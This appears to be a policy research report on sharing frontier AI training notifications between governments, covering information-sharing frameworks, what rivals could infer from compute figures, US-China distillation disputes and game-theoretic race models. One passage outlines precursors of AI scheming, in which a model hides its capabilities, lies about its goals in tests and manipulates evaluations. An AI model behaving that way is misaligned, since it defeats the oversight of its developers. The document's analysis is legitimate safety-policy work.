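He thinks keeping locations secret will become less useful because a cluster that draws a gigawatt makes economic sense only for a frontier training run, and satellites can already detect gas turbines and power connections. The point about satellites is convincing. The economic argument is probably weaker than when he made it in January 2025, because developers now use more computation to run deployed models, so a very large cluster may not be training anything.

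Belfield's proposal divides information between the public and trusted actors such as home governments. It doesn't distinguish between foreign states, so it gives the United States no reason to treat the United Kingdom differently from China. His later paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, comes closer to addressing which governments should receive information. He expects national testing institutes to want to tell each other, for instance, that a company plans to start training on 1 September. He thinks companies would benefit because they would prefer the institutes to harmonise their work. But he doesn't give a rule for deciding which institutes should be told about a training run.

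### Two tests and three tiers

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International* (Thurnherr, 2025) contains a rule of this kind for what the British and American institutes should share with the International Network, a group of government AI testing institutes launched in 2024. The British and American institutes have better access to frontier developers than their counterparts elsewhere.

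Her method begins by asking whether sharing a piece of information would do any good. It might help the institutes agree on risks and standards, increase trust between them, or help the less experienced ones to contribute. If it would, an official applies two tests:

1. Does the information include anything proprietary or otherwise sensitive?
2. If it leaked, could it advance research into AI capabilities or increase risks to national security?

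The answer to each test can be yes, no or unclear. If both answers are no, the information belongs to the tier Thurnherr calls "No Brainers", and the institute should share it with the Network by default. If either answer is yes, the information falls in the "High Trust" tier, which the institute keeps from the Network for now but might share bilaterally with a trusted ally. The remaining cases form a "Gray Area", where the institute decides case by case according to its country's priorities.

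The lowest tier includes standards for testing models, lessons on building an institute, definitions of an AI incident, and software such as Inspect, UK AISI's testing platform. Forecasts of future models' abilities belong in the gray area because they are useful for planning but could also encourage criminals to seek access to a particular model. Detailed testing methods also belong there, since techniques that reveal a dangerous ability can also help someone misuse it. The top tier contains model weights, secret algorithms, and detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers.

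Test results from before a model's release belong in the top tier, along with access to the model itself, if the institute shares them before release, and in the gray area just below if it shares them afterward. Thurnherr gives two reasons for placing earlier sharing in the top tier. A company that fears its competitors will learn about an unreleased product may stop cooperating with its home state's institute, which often cannot compel it to cooperate. A leak could also show the state's geopolitical competitors which lines of research are promising. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so sharing with one ally may be acceptable even when sharing with the whole Network is not.

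How much this reasoning applies depends on the law. Thurnherr acknowledges that keeping companies' goodwill would matter less if institutes could require them to provide information. Where notification is compulsory, as in the European Union, a company cannot lawfully respond to a careless disclosure by withholding its next notification, but the danger of a leak remains. UK AISI depends on voluntary access, so British officials have to worry about both leaks and losing companies' cooperation.

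Thurnherr's categories do not include training notifications, and it is unclear where they fall under her tests. The planned dates and total compute of the invented run would be of little use to a rival's engineers or to a terrorist, so the answer to the second test is probably no. The first test is harder to answer because Belfield thinks companies may regard even the dates as commercially sensitive. An official who agrees would answer yes and keep the notification from the Network. An official who thinks a competitor would learn little from a date and a rounded number might answer "unclear" and send it. The developer could settle the question by announcing the run publicly.

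Thurnherr also recognises that her categories are broad and suggests dividing them further. Results from a test of biological knowledge, for example, may be much more sensitive than results from other tests.

### Sorting findings by danger

To make that division, Pistillo and Stix, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, propose sorting information about a model by how close it is to a dangerous ability. They break the ability down into "precursory capabilities", which are simpler skills that the final one requires. In their analogy, a thief who wants to empty a vault has to know how to open locks, which in turn requires good hand-eye coordination and knowledge of how locks work.

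Pistillo and Stix's example from AI is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers. An early precursor is the model's ability to reason about itself. Later, it can reason that people have power over it, and then that it is less likely to achieve its goals if they discover them. Closer still to the final ability, it can hide its capabilities or lie about its goals during tests. In the last zone, it can manipulate the tests without anyone noticing. The sequence is meant as an illustration, and developers and institutes would have to agree on a fuller version for each dangerous ability.

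They make four recommendations for using these zones. A company should report a precursor when it first finds it in its own tests, before release. It should send the report to an AI safety institute. The institute should protect the information more strictly the closer the finding is to the final ability, and classify it if necessary. The institute should then alert institutes in other countries if they can protect the information adequately.

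Governments already have tools for controlling who receives sensitive information. American officials mark some documents "REL TO", followed by the countries or organisations that may receive them. Intelligence reports can also have a "tearline", a section that gives the substance without revealing sensitive sources or methods, which officials can release more widely. The EU has agreements on classified information with both Britain and the United States. The agreement with Britain bars each side from disclosing the other's classified information without prior written approval.

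Suppose on day 60 of the hypothetical training run, the developer finds that a trial version can break into a type of control system used in power grids. Thurnherr's method would withhold this finding from the Network until the model's release, though the US government might tell a close ally. Pistillo and Stix want the American institute to alert its counterparts as soon as possible. In practice the two approaches may lead to similar results, because few institutes may have systems secure enough to receive the warning.

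That condition requires more security as the danger rises, so the most alarming findings may reach the fewest governments. A country with weak cyber defences is more likely both to fail to meet it and to suffer from an attack. A tearline would help, since Washington could warn such a country to protect its power grid without explaining what the model had done. But the country would then have to spend money based on a claim it could not check.

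Pistillo and Stix also prefer recipients that are not regulators, because companies may speak more freely if the information cannot lead to a fine. The European AI Office is a regulator, so they suggest separating the staff who receive such information from those who enforce the law. However, Article 78 of the EU's AI Act may prevent UK AISI from receiving information from the EU because it is not a regulator.

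The taxonomy is little help on day 0, when there is no model to test. A developer can predict which zone its model will reach, as Belfield suggests in his item on expected capability, but the prediction may be wrong.

### The recipient's abilities and needs

Sorting the information settles only part of the question, since one government may be able to use a report that another could neither understand nor protect. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, list four characteristics that a government recipient should have:

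- it can keep highly sensitive information secure;
- it has the technical competence to understand the reports;
- it has the resources and legal authority to respond;
- it is independent enough to act impartially.

They propose that developers report details of current and upcoming training runs only to governments. Their list goes further than Belfield's and includes the model's architecture, the training techniques and the objectives that the developer trains it to pursue. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks and safeguards. A developer could also share some information, such as evidence of a dangerous ability, with only some of a government's agencies.

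Kolt and colleagues give American and British bodies as examples of suitable recipients, but they do not discuss whether an American developer should report to a British body. Even UK AISI would have trouble meeting their third condition if it were read strictly, because the institute relies on voluntary access. The European Commission would meet that condition more easily.

Kolt and colleagues' framework has two other features that governments could borrow. First, to prevent free-riding, developers receive information only if they contribute it. If states adopted this rule, countries without frontier developers would have no training notifications to offer, but they could still qualify if the others accepted incident reports or help with testing instead. Second, the framework removes the developer's name from potentially damaging reports. Kolt and colleagues would do this mainly for reports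 to other developers and experts, and they warn that readers may be able to guess the name from the tests described. A government with weaker security could also receive the anonymous version, though it might easily guess the name because there are so few frontier developers.

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, start from the problems that states face. They use four factors to decide whether an issue needs international handling, and all four seem to apply to training notifications:

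- *Cross-border externalities* are effects on people in other countries, such as attacks that use a foreign model.
- *Regulatory arbitrage* occurs when companies move to avoid strict rules, for instance by training in a country that doesn't require notification.
- *Uneven governance capacity* means that some states are much less able to oversee AI than others. Most cannot test a frontier model themselves.
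- *Interoperability* is the ability of different national rules to work together. European and Californian thresholds and duties differ, for example.

Dennis and colleagues examined nine policy areas and found strong benefits from international handling in five: oversight of compute providers, model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management and content provenance (tracing where a piece of media came from). The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. Training notifications were not a separate area. Oversight of compute providers is probably the closest, since a provider's records can also reveal a large training run.

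International handling also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists long negotiations, limits on national sovereignty and fewer chances for countries to experiment with different rules. These drawbacks seem modest for a common reporting form but much larger for a duty to send every report to every state. The four factors support common rules but do not show that every government should see every notification.

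The frameworks also conflict over capacity. Kolt and colleagues make capacity a condition of receiving information, while Dennis and colleagues see a lack of it in some countries as a reason to cooperate. A stronger institute could satisfy both by interpreting the report and sending weaker institutes its conclusions, with advice on what to do. The weaker institutes would then depend on the stronger one's judgement and honesty.

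### Four possible recipients of the invented run

Suppose the American developer gives the US government everything on Belfield's list, reports the finding about power grids on day 60 and plans to release the model on day 130. The government considers four possible recipients. Britain is a close ally with a testing institute. Kenya belongs to the International Network but has no frontier developer. The third recipient is a country outside the Network whose power grid relies on the vulnerable control system. China is a rival. The table shows what the frameworks suggest for each country, with "unsettled" where the answer is unclear.

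| Information | Britain | Kenya | Exposed country | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing standards and incident definitions | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Dates and compute of the run | Yes, in confidence | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Finding about power grids | Yes | Warning without details, unless security is adequate | Warning without details | Unsettled |
| Access before release | Possibly | No | No | No |
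| Unpublished test results, after release | Probably | Case by case | Unsettled | Probably not |
| Full security details | Probably not | No | No | No |

The case for telling **Britain** is the strongest. Notice of the dates would let UK AISI plan for about a month of testing between day 100 and release. Thurnherr's exception for trusted allies covers the test results and access to the model. But Britain would have little practical use for the full security details, and every extra copy would be another target for spies.

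For **Kenya**, the frameworks agree on sharing general material, such as standards and software, and on withholding access before release. Whether Kenya should receive the notification is harder to decide. Thurnherr's method treats the Network as a single recipient, so Kenya would receive the same as Japan or Canada unless Washington made a separate arrangement with one of them. American officials would have to examine the Kenyan institute to apply the four conditions of Kolt and colleagues. Belfield's argument that schools and job centres need time to prepare applies in Nairobi as much as in Chicago. If Washington accepts that argument, having the developer publish the dates may be simpler than having officials decide which members can keep them secret.

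The **exposed country** needs the finding about power grids most urgently, but the frameworks give that need little weight. Thurnherr asks whether sharing would foster consensus, trust or capacity in a network to which this country does not belong. Kolt and colleagues ask whether the recipient is competent and secure. Only harm across borders, the first of Dennis and colleagues' factors, directly supports telling the country. The obvious way to do so would be a tearline warning that operators should update a certain control system before day 130 because AI models may soon be able to attack it. The warning need not name the developer or mention the training run. The country would lose little by not knowing the run's total compute, so it may have a weaker claim to the training notification than to the warning.

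**China** appears in Thurnherr's reasoning only indirectly, as a geopolitical competitor that might benefit from a leak. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) deals with rivals directly, although its subject is joint research. It finds that cooperation could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or give the rival an opportunity to cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Research on verification and on shared protocols may still be suitable for cooperation, according to the paper.

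For the invented run, the four risks rule out giving China access to the model or the security details. Sharing the dates and the compute would not enable sabotage or show anyone how to build a model, though Chinese officials might still infer something about American progress. The finding about power grids is the hardest to decide on. China may use the same control systems and could protect them if it knew, but Chinese intelligence could also use the warning to attack grids elsewhere. Bucknall and colleagues observe that rivals sometimes cooperate against dangers that neither can manage alone, such as international crime. Whether the grid finding concerns such a danger depends on who else could soon have a similar model.

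If the developer were Chinese, the home government would be China's and the rival would be the United States. The same tests would apply, but Thurnherr wrote them for two institutes that already had allies in a network, so Chinese officials would have to decide which governments, if any, belonged in the column for Britain.

### Judgement in place of measurement

These frameworks help officials ask the right questions, but the answers are based on opinion. Thurnherr rates each category of information as low risk, high risk or unclear, and many of her ratings are "unclear". Neither she nor Kolt and colleagues estimate how likely a recipient is to leak a report or how much damage a leak would do.

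The choice of recipients can depend on those missing numbers. Suppose that Washington sends the day 60 finding to ten institutes and that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it before release. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. If each institute's chance is 5 per cent, the chance of at least one leak is about 40 per cent. If Britain were the only recipient, it would be 2 or 5 per cent. An official who put each institute's risk at 2 per cent might warn all ten, while a colleague who put it at 5 per cent might warn only Britain. Both could defend their choice with the same framework, and neither would have data to show that the other was wrong.

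## What American and Chinese developers would give away

The damage from a leak would depend on what a rival could work out from the report. A training notification may contain only a few facts, but a competent reader can derive others from them.

### What a rival could infer from a short report

Suppose the notification of the invented run gives only the total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the start date and the length of 100 days. A rival's analyst adds two assumptions. Each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, and an hour on one chip costs $2. The rest is arithmetic:

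- 1.2 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 3 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 83 million chip-hours
- 83 million chip-hours × $2 = about $167 million
- 83 million chip-hours ÷ 2,400 hours = about 35,000 chips

The earlier estimate of 28,000 chips assumed that they ran at half their peak speed. These results are rough. If each chip's useful speed is between 3 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^14 operations per second and the price is between $1.50 and $3 per chip-hour, the cost could be from $100 million to $333 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

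Since FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens, the analyst can also work out that the model's parameters multiplied by its training tokens come to about 2 × 10^25. The true values of 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens fit, but so do 800 billion and 25 trillion. A developer that explains its total by listing both numbers removes this uncertainty. After the release, the rival can also compare the model's performance with its compute. If the model is far better than others trained with similar compute, the developer has probably found a better way to train, though the rival won't know what it is.

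Outsiders can already estimate some of this information. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute and grades its confidence in them. It rates its estimate of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 "confident" and its estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 "speculative", and it gives no figure for recent Claude models. Reporting total training compute would therefore give outsiders new information about many closed American models.

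Outsiders can estimate the number of chips more easily, using company announcements and satellite images of data centres. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 35,000 chips need about 50 megawatts, though a site may not use all its power for one run. Cloud companies advertise rental prices, so anyone who knows the chip-hours can estimate the cost. The start date is probably the hardest to find out unless the company announces it or an employee talks.

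### Which contents are most sensitive

A fuller report could reveal much more than dates and costs. The table ranks its possible contents from least to most sensitive, based on what a rival could do with each item without other help.

| Content | What a rival could do with it | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Bring forward its own launch or cut its prices | Until the release |
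| Cost | Estimate profit margins and plan its own spending | Perhaps a year |
| Data sources | Buy or collect the same data | Several generations of models |
| Algorithms | Train every later model more cheaply | Until others discover or publish the method |
| Security weaknesses | Break in and steal any of the other items | Until the developer repairs them |
| Model weights | Run the finished model without paying for its training | Until better models are widely available |

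Thurnherr doesn't rank the items within her most restricted tier, and the order in the table is debatable, especially for data. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training will account for 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from 5 per cent in early 2024. Qian argues that developers in both countries pre-train on largely the same internet text. But post-training needs specialised data that they have to make or buy, so a list of those sources may now be worth almost as much as an algorithm.

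A government that only wants to know that a large model is coming doesn't need any of the last four items.

### Telling a government and telling a competitor

A company that shared its training plans with a competitor would take a legal risk that it doesn't take by sharing them with a government. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit companies from making agreements that restrict competition. Courts can treat an exchange of commercial plans as evidence of such an agreement, and in Europe the exchange can itself be a breach.

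If the hypothetical developer told its closest competitor that it would release its model on day 130, for example, the competitor might not cut prices before then, and customers would pay more. Telling a government department the date wouldn't have this effect, because the department doesn't sell a competing model.

If officials passed each developer's plans to the others, the companies would know as much as if they had met in private, and a company that reported its plans so that officials would pass them on could be breaking the law. A government that receives the plans should therefore keep each developer's plans from the others.

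If a developer fears that a foreign government will pass its plans to a company in that country, it would have to rely on trade secret law and on whatever confidentiality terms its own government has negotiated. Competition law won't help, because its purpose is to keep markets competitive rather than to protect secrets.

### The American complaint about copying

American developers and officials fear that sharing information with more recipients would lead to leaks that help China catch up. They also argue that Chinese companies are already taking what they can through distillation, which involves asking American models large numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers.

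In February 2026, Anthropic made the most specific public accusation against a single company. It said that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts for 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, according to PJ Media's *Chinese Company Releases AI Model That Is Fueling Awe* (2026), a report on a partisan conservative site. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July. A senior White House official then accused it of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build K3, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*.

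MeriTalk reports that in a joint advisory on 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens across millions of interactions since late 2024. According to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, the agencies said the companies had routed requests through multiple pathways to get around restrictions and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

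A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry also promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. In an earlier reply to the accusation about K3, the ministry said that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.

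The Chinese government has replied by defending the technique, which is common, but the American government is also complaining about fake accounts and broken terms of use. Outsiders would need the American companies' account records to check the numbers, and the Chinese companies' training records to find out what they did with the answers. Beijing hasn't published evidence for its countercharge either.

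Even if the American figures are right, they don't show how much copying contributed to the Chinese models. Ten billion tokens would be only 0.02 per cent of the 50 trillion in the invented run. Copied answers can't replace pre-training, though a small number of good ones may help a lot in post-training. Timing also limits what Moonshot could have copied from Anthropic's best model. If the White House official meant Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, Moonshot had at most about six weeks to use it before releasing K3, which was only enough time to affect the last stages of training. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a commentary on a model from Z.ai, says the simplest explanation for the model's strong results is that the company is very good at its work.

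The dispute matters less for sharing training notifications than it may seem, because a company needs access to a model to distil it, and the compute total and dates don't provide that. Letting foreign testers use a model before release is riskier, because they could collect its answers before anyone else. But the dispute makes both sides less likely to describe their training data honestly, since a Chinese company that listed Claude's answers as a source would confirm the accusation, and an American company that listed DeepSeek's would confirm the countercharge.

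### Chinese reasons for silence

A Chinese developer has to worry about what a report would show about its chips. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* describes scrutiny of alleged smuggling in November 2026.

Suppose the invented run took place in China and the developer reported only its compute and dates. American officials could divide the compute by the length of the run and conclude that the developer had the equivalent of 35,000 H100 chips. If they knew of legal sales of only 10,000, they would ask where the other 25,000 came from. The developer might have used Chinese chips instead, perhaps 50,000 of them if each did half as much useful work. It might also have rented chips in another country or bought smuggled ones. The report wouldn't prove any of these, but it would give officials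 a reason to investigate.

The developer would also have to consider which officials would read its report. In the United States, the Commerce Department both tests frontier models and administers export controls. The two governments could agree not to use reports for enforcement, but a Chinese company would have little reason to rely on that agreement while US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is threatening sanctions over distillation. Prothom Alo also says Washington is reportedly considering a ban or curbs on foreign open models, which would cause Chinese developers to lose American users.

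A low compute figure could also cause trouble, because it might confirm that a company was behind. Chinese developers currently benefit from some uncertainty about how far behind they are. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably the better one, because it chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public, although the estimate comes from a rival country's government.

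A Chinese developer may see a risk in reporting any figure for training compute. A high figure raises questions about how it got its chips. A low figure confirms that the developer lags if its model performs poorly, and invites another accusation of distillation if the model performs well.

### What Chinese developers already publish

Chinese companies nevertheless publish a good deal about their training, because most of the leading ones release their models' weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters and study the design, and many developers also publish a technical report. Epoch AI therefore describes its estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 as "confident", but its estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, whose weights are private, as "speculative".

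Outsiders can check some of these disclosures against each other. In *80,000 Hours' China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript, the presenter recalls DeepSeek's claim that it trained its breakthrough model for $6 million, a figure that refers to the final training of DeepSeek-V3. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 3 million chip-hours. To reach Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, each chip would have to do about 3.1 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That is quite plausible, and somewhat slower than the chips in the invented run, so the claimed cost fits the estimated compute.

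Moonshot's disclosures about K3 are more recent and less complete. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model* reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only 16 of the model's 896 specialised sub-networks at a time. Moonshot also named two changes to the design and said they helped make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning extra compute and data into capability. American companies would usually treat such details as trade secrets.

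K3's design uses 16 of 896 sub-networks, or about 1.8 per cent, for each token. That amounts to at least 50 billion parameters, and more if some parameters are always active. With 50 billion, K3 would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 33 trillion training tokens. But the published description doesn't include the number of training tokens, which a regulator would need to estimate the total compute.

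American developers have become more secretive over the same period, at least about closed models. In a commentary on Stanford's 2026 AI Index, Fudan University notes that major developers are disclosing less about their training data and model sizes. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

American and Chinese developers would give up different things in an exchange of notifications. An American company with a closed model would mainly disclose its compute total. A Chinese company that planned to release the weights would reveal much of this within months anyway, so it would lose the secrecy of its hardware and of its plans before release.

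### Whether secrecy protects a lead

If secrecy about training protected the American lead, the lead should have held up as American companies disclosed less. Estimates of the lead vary widely. After the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and analysts in Shen (2026), *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, thought K3 could narrow the lead to weeks. By contrast, Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

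Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a gap of 3 per cent in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. It bases this on a benchmark on which the best American model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's scored 81.1. When the leading models all score this high, a two-point difference can represent months of progress.

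Harder tests show a wider gap. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On another set of 41 tasks, the best American models took full control of the target 20 times on average, and K3 never did. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. That would make sense, since a distilled model learns only from the answers the original model gives, and the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.

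Estimates in months are easier to compare with the time it takes to train a model. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, UK AISI puts the gap for open-weight Chinese models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The lag seems to be about half a year, and it has probably shrunk a little since 2025.

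So greater secrecy has not widened the lead. The lead might still have shrunk faster without it, particularly if American companies had published their algorithms. Secrecy about compute totals, however, probably made little difference, because knowing that an American company is using 35,000 chips doesn't help a competitor that can't get them. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and Qian considers the supply of advanced chips the main limit on Chinese developers.

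The dates of a training run and release are a better reason for secrecy. If the American developer notified the European Commission 46 days before training and released the model 130 days after training began, a leak of the notification could give a Chinese competitor almost six months' warning, which is about as long as the American lead. A competitor with enough chips could start a larger run of its own, and one without them could prepare a cheaper product to release the same week. But frontier companies assume that their rivals are always training something, so the warning would be valuable mainly if the planned run was unusually large.

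Officials in Washington can't use an estimate of the gap to decide how much to share unless they decide how large a lead they need. Qian asked people there how far ahead would be far enough, and no one had a clear answer. She concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". On that view, even a trivial benefit to China counts against sending a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution sees more room for agreement. He told AFP that Trump found it easier to approve talks with China on AI because he was confident in the American lead.

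## What formal models say about informing a rival

A report can change what a rival does even if it contains nothing worth copying. If Chinese officials learned that an American developer was about to start a training run far larger than any before, they might give up trying to match it or press their own developers to skip safety tests. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out when each response is likely.

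### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

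In the model, a team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. At e = 1, a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. The other important parameter, μ, is how much capability matters in deciding who wins. When μ is high, a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

The paper calculates the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety, under three conditions. With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, everyone knows everything. For two teams, the formulas reduce to these:

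| Information | Chance of disaster | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − μ/(2e), or 0 if μ is at least 2e | 0% | 0% |
| Private | 1 − 2μ/(3(e + 1)) if μ is below e + 1; otherwise (e + 1)²/(3μ²) | 33% | 56% |
| Public | 1 − μ/(3e) + (μ − e)³/(3eμ²), if μ is at least e | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case in which teams don't know their own capability, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Today's frontier developers know much more about where they stand. For reporting, the relevant comparison is therefore between private and public information, since a training notification moves a rival from private information closer to public information.

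### Why more information can increase the danger

If e = 1, μ = 2 and the leading team has a capability of 1.5, its best choice with private information is a safety level of half its capability, or 0.75. This leaves a 25 per cent chance of disaster.

Now suppose each team learns the other's capability, and the rival's is 1.3. If the leader kept its safety level at 0.75, its score would be 0.75, and the rival could beat it by choosing a safety level just below 0.55. The rival would accept the resulting 45 per cent chance of disaster because losing is worth nothing to it. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2, which raises its score to 1.3. The rival could match that only by taking no precautions at all. The chance of disaster is now 80 per cent.

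If the rival's capability were 0.5 instead, the leader could choose complete safety and still win. Information therefore helps when the teams are far apart and does harm when they are close. Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have, the harm outweighs the benefit in this case, and information raises the chance of disaster from 33 to 42 per cent.

When enmity and μ are both low, public information can be safer than private information, as the last column of the table shows. The claim in the paper's abstract that more information increases the danger is therefore too simple. With low enmity and μ, even a leader with a capability of 0.75 chooses a safety level of only 0.5 if it can't see its rival's capability. If it could see that the rival was at 0.25, it would choose complete safety.

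Adding a third team to the case with e = 1 and μ = 2 raises the danger to 50 per cent with private information and 53 per cent with public information. In this model, the danger depends on how many teams are in the race, not on how many governments receive a report, so telling Kenya about the invented run would make no difference unless the news reached another developer.

### When luck can decide the race

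Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. In their model of two states, k is a state's capability minus its safety, and the first state's chance of winning is:

exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

The parameter m is called "decisiveness". With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20. As m rises without limit, luck disappears and the result matches that of the earlier model.

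Their main finding is that public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, the result reverses at a decisiveness of m = 6. When luck matters, two closely matched states gain less from cutting corners, so learning that they are close does less harm. Learning that the gap is large still leads them to cut fewer corners. Even in a race without luck, openness can add little danger. For the same enmity and maximum capability, the formulas for such a race give a danger of about 49 per cent whether information is public or private.

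Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with two examples from the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information might have prevented the race. They cite Sputnik, the first satellite, as an example of the opposite effect. Its public launch in October 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind and led President Eisenhower to speed up a programme he had neglected.

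The United States built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them after it had discovered that it was overestimating the number of Soviet missiles, so bad information can't explain the whole build-up. The case still shows that an exaggerated claim can do more harm than silence, which matters if a government can't check the training reports it receives.

Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a field's development and high towards the end, when researchers know what they have to do. The regular relationship between compute and performance suggests that it is fairly high, while surprises in post-training suggest that it is lower. They recommended openness for technologies at an early stage, and could then cite experts who expected human-level AI to be decades away. If the end of the race is now closer, their model supports more caution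 about openness.

A large gap between rivals reduces the danger in some models but not in others. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper published by GovAI, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap increases the danger when enmity is high. A very hostile government that learned it was far behind might take more risks rather than give up.

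### Checking a rival without gaining an advantage over it

States may also want reports to check that a rival is keeping an agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit weapons when doing so would save both sides money. A state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, so fear of cheating is not enough to explain this. But states also have to consider what else the inspectors would learn.

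In their model, one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. For an agreement to last, the first state must expect to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the agreement that the cheater stands to lose. G is what the cheater gains from arming successfully, compared with being caught, and k is the cost of the attempt. If λ is 0.2, S is 10, k is 1 and G is 25, the monitoring state has to detect at least 25 per cent of the efforts that haven't yet succeeded. The required share rises with the gain from arming, reaching 62.5 per cent if G is 40.

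Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their model also has a maximum, the security requirement. Monitoring beyond it exposes so much that the other side would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. States can agree on any level of monitoring between the two limits. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible. But if spies and satellites already provide enough information, the states need no inspections.

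The treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit this pattern well. The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They didn't limit air forces, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft and only inspectors could have checked compliance. Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. Iraq later kept inspectors out of Saddam Hussein's palaces, and Coe and Vaynman argue that he was protecting himself from a coup rather than hiding weapons. In the 1980s, American negotiators found a way to check missiles leaving a Soviet factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones, and the two sides signed a treaty.

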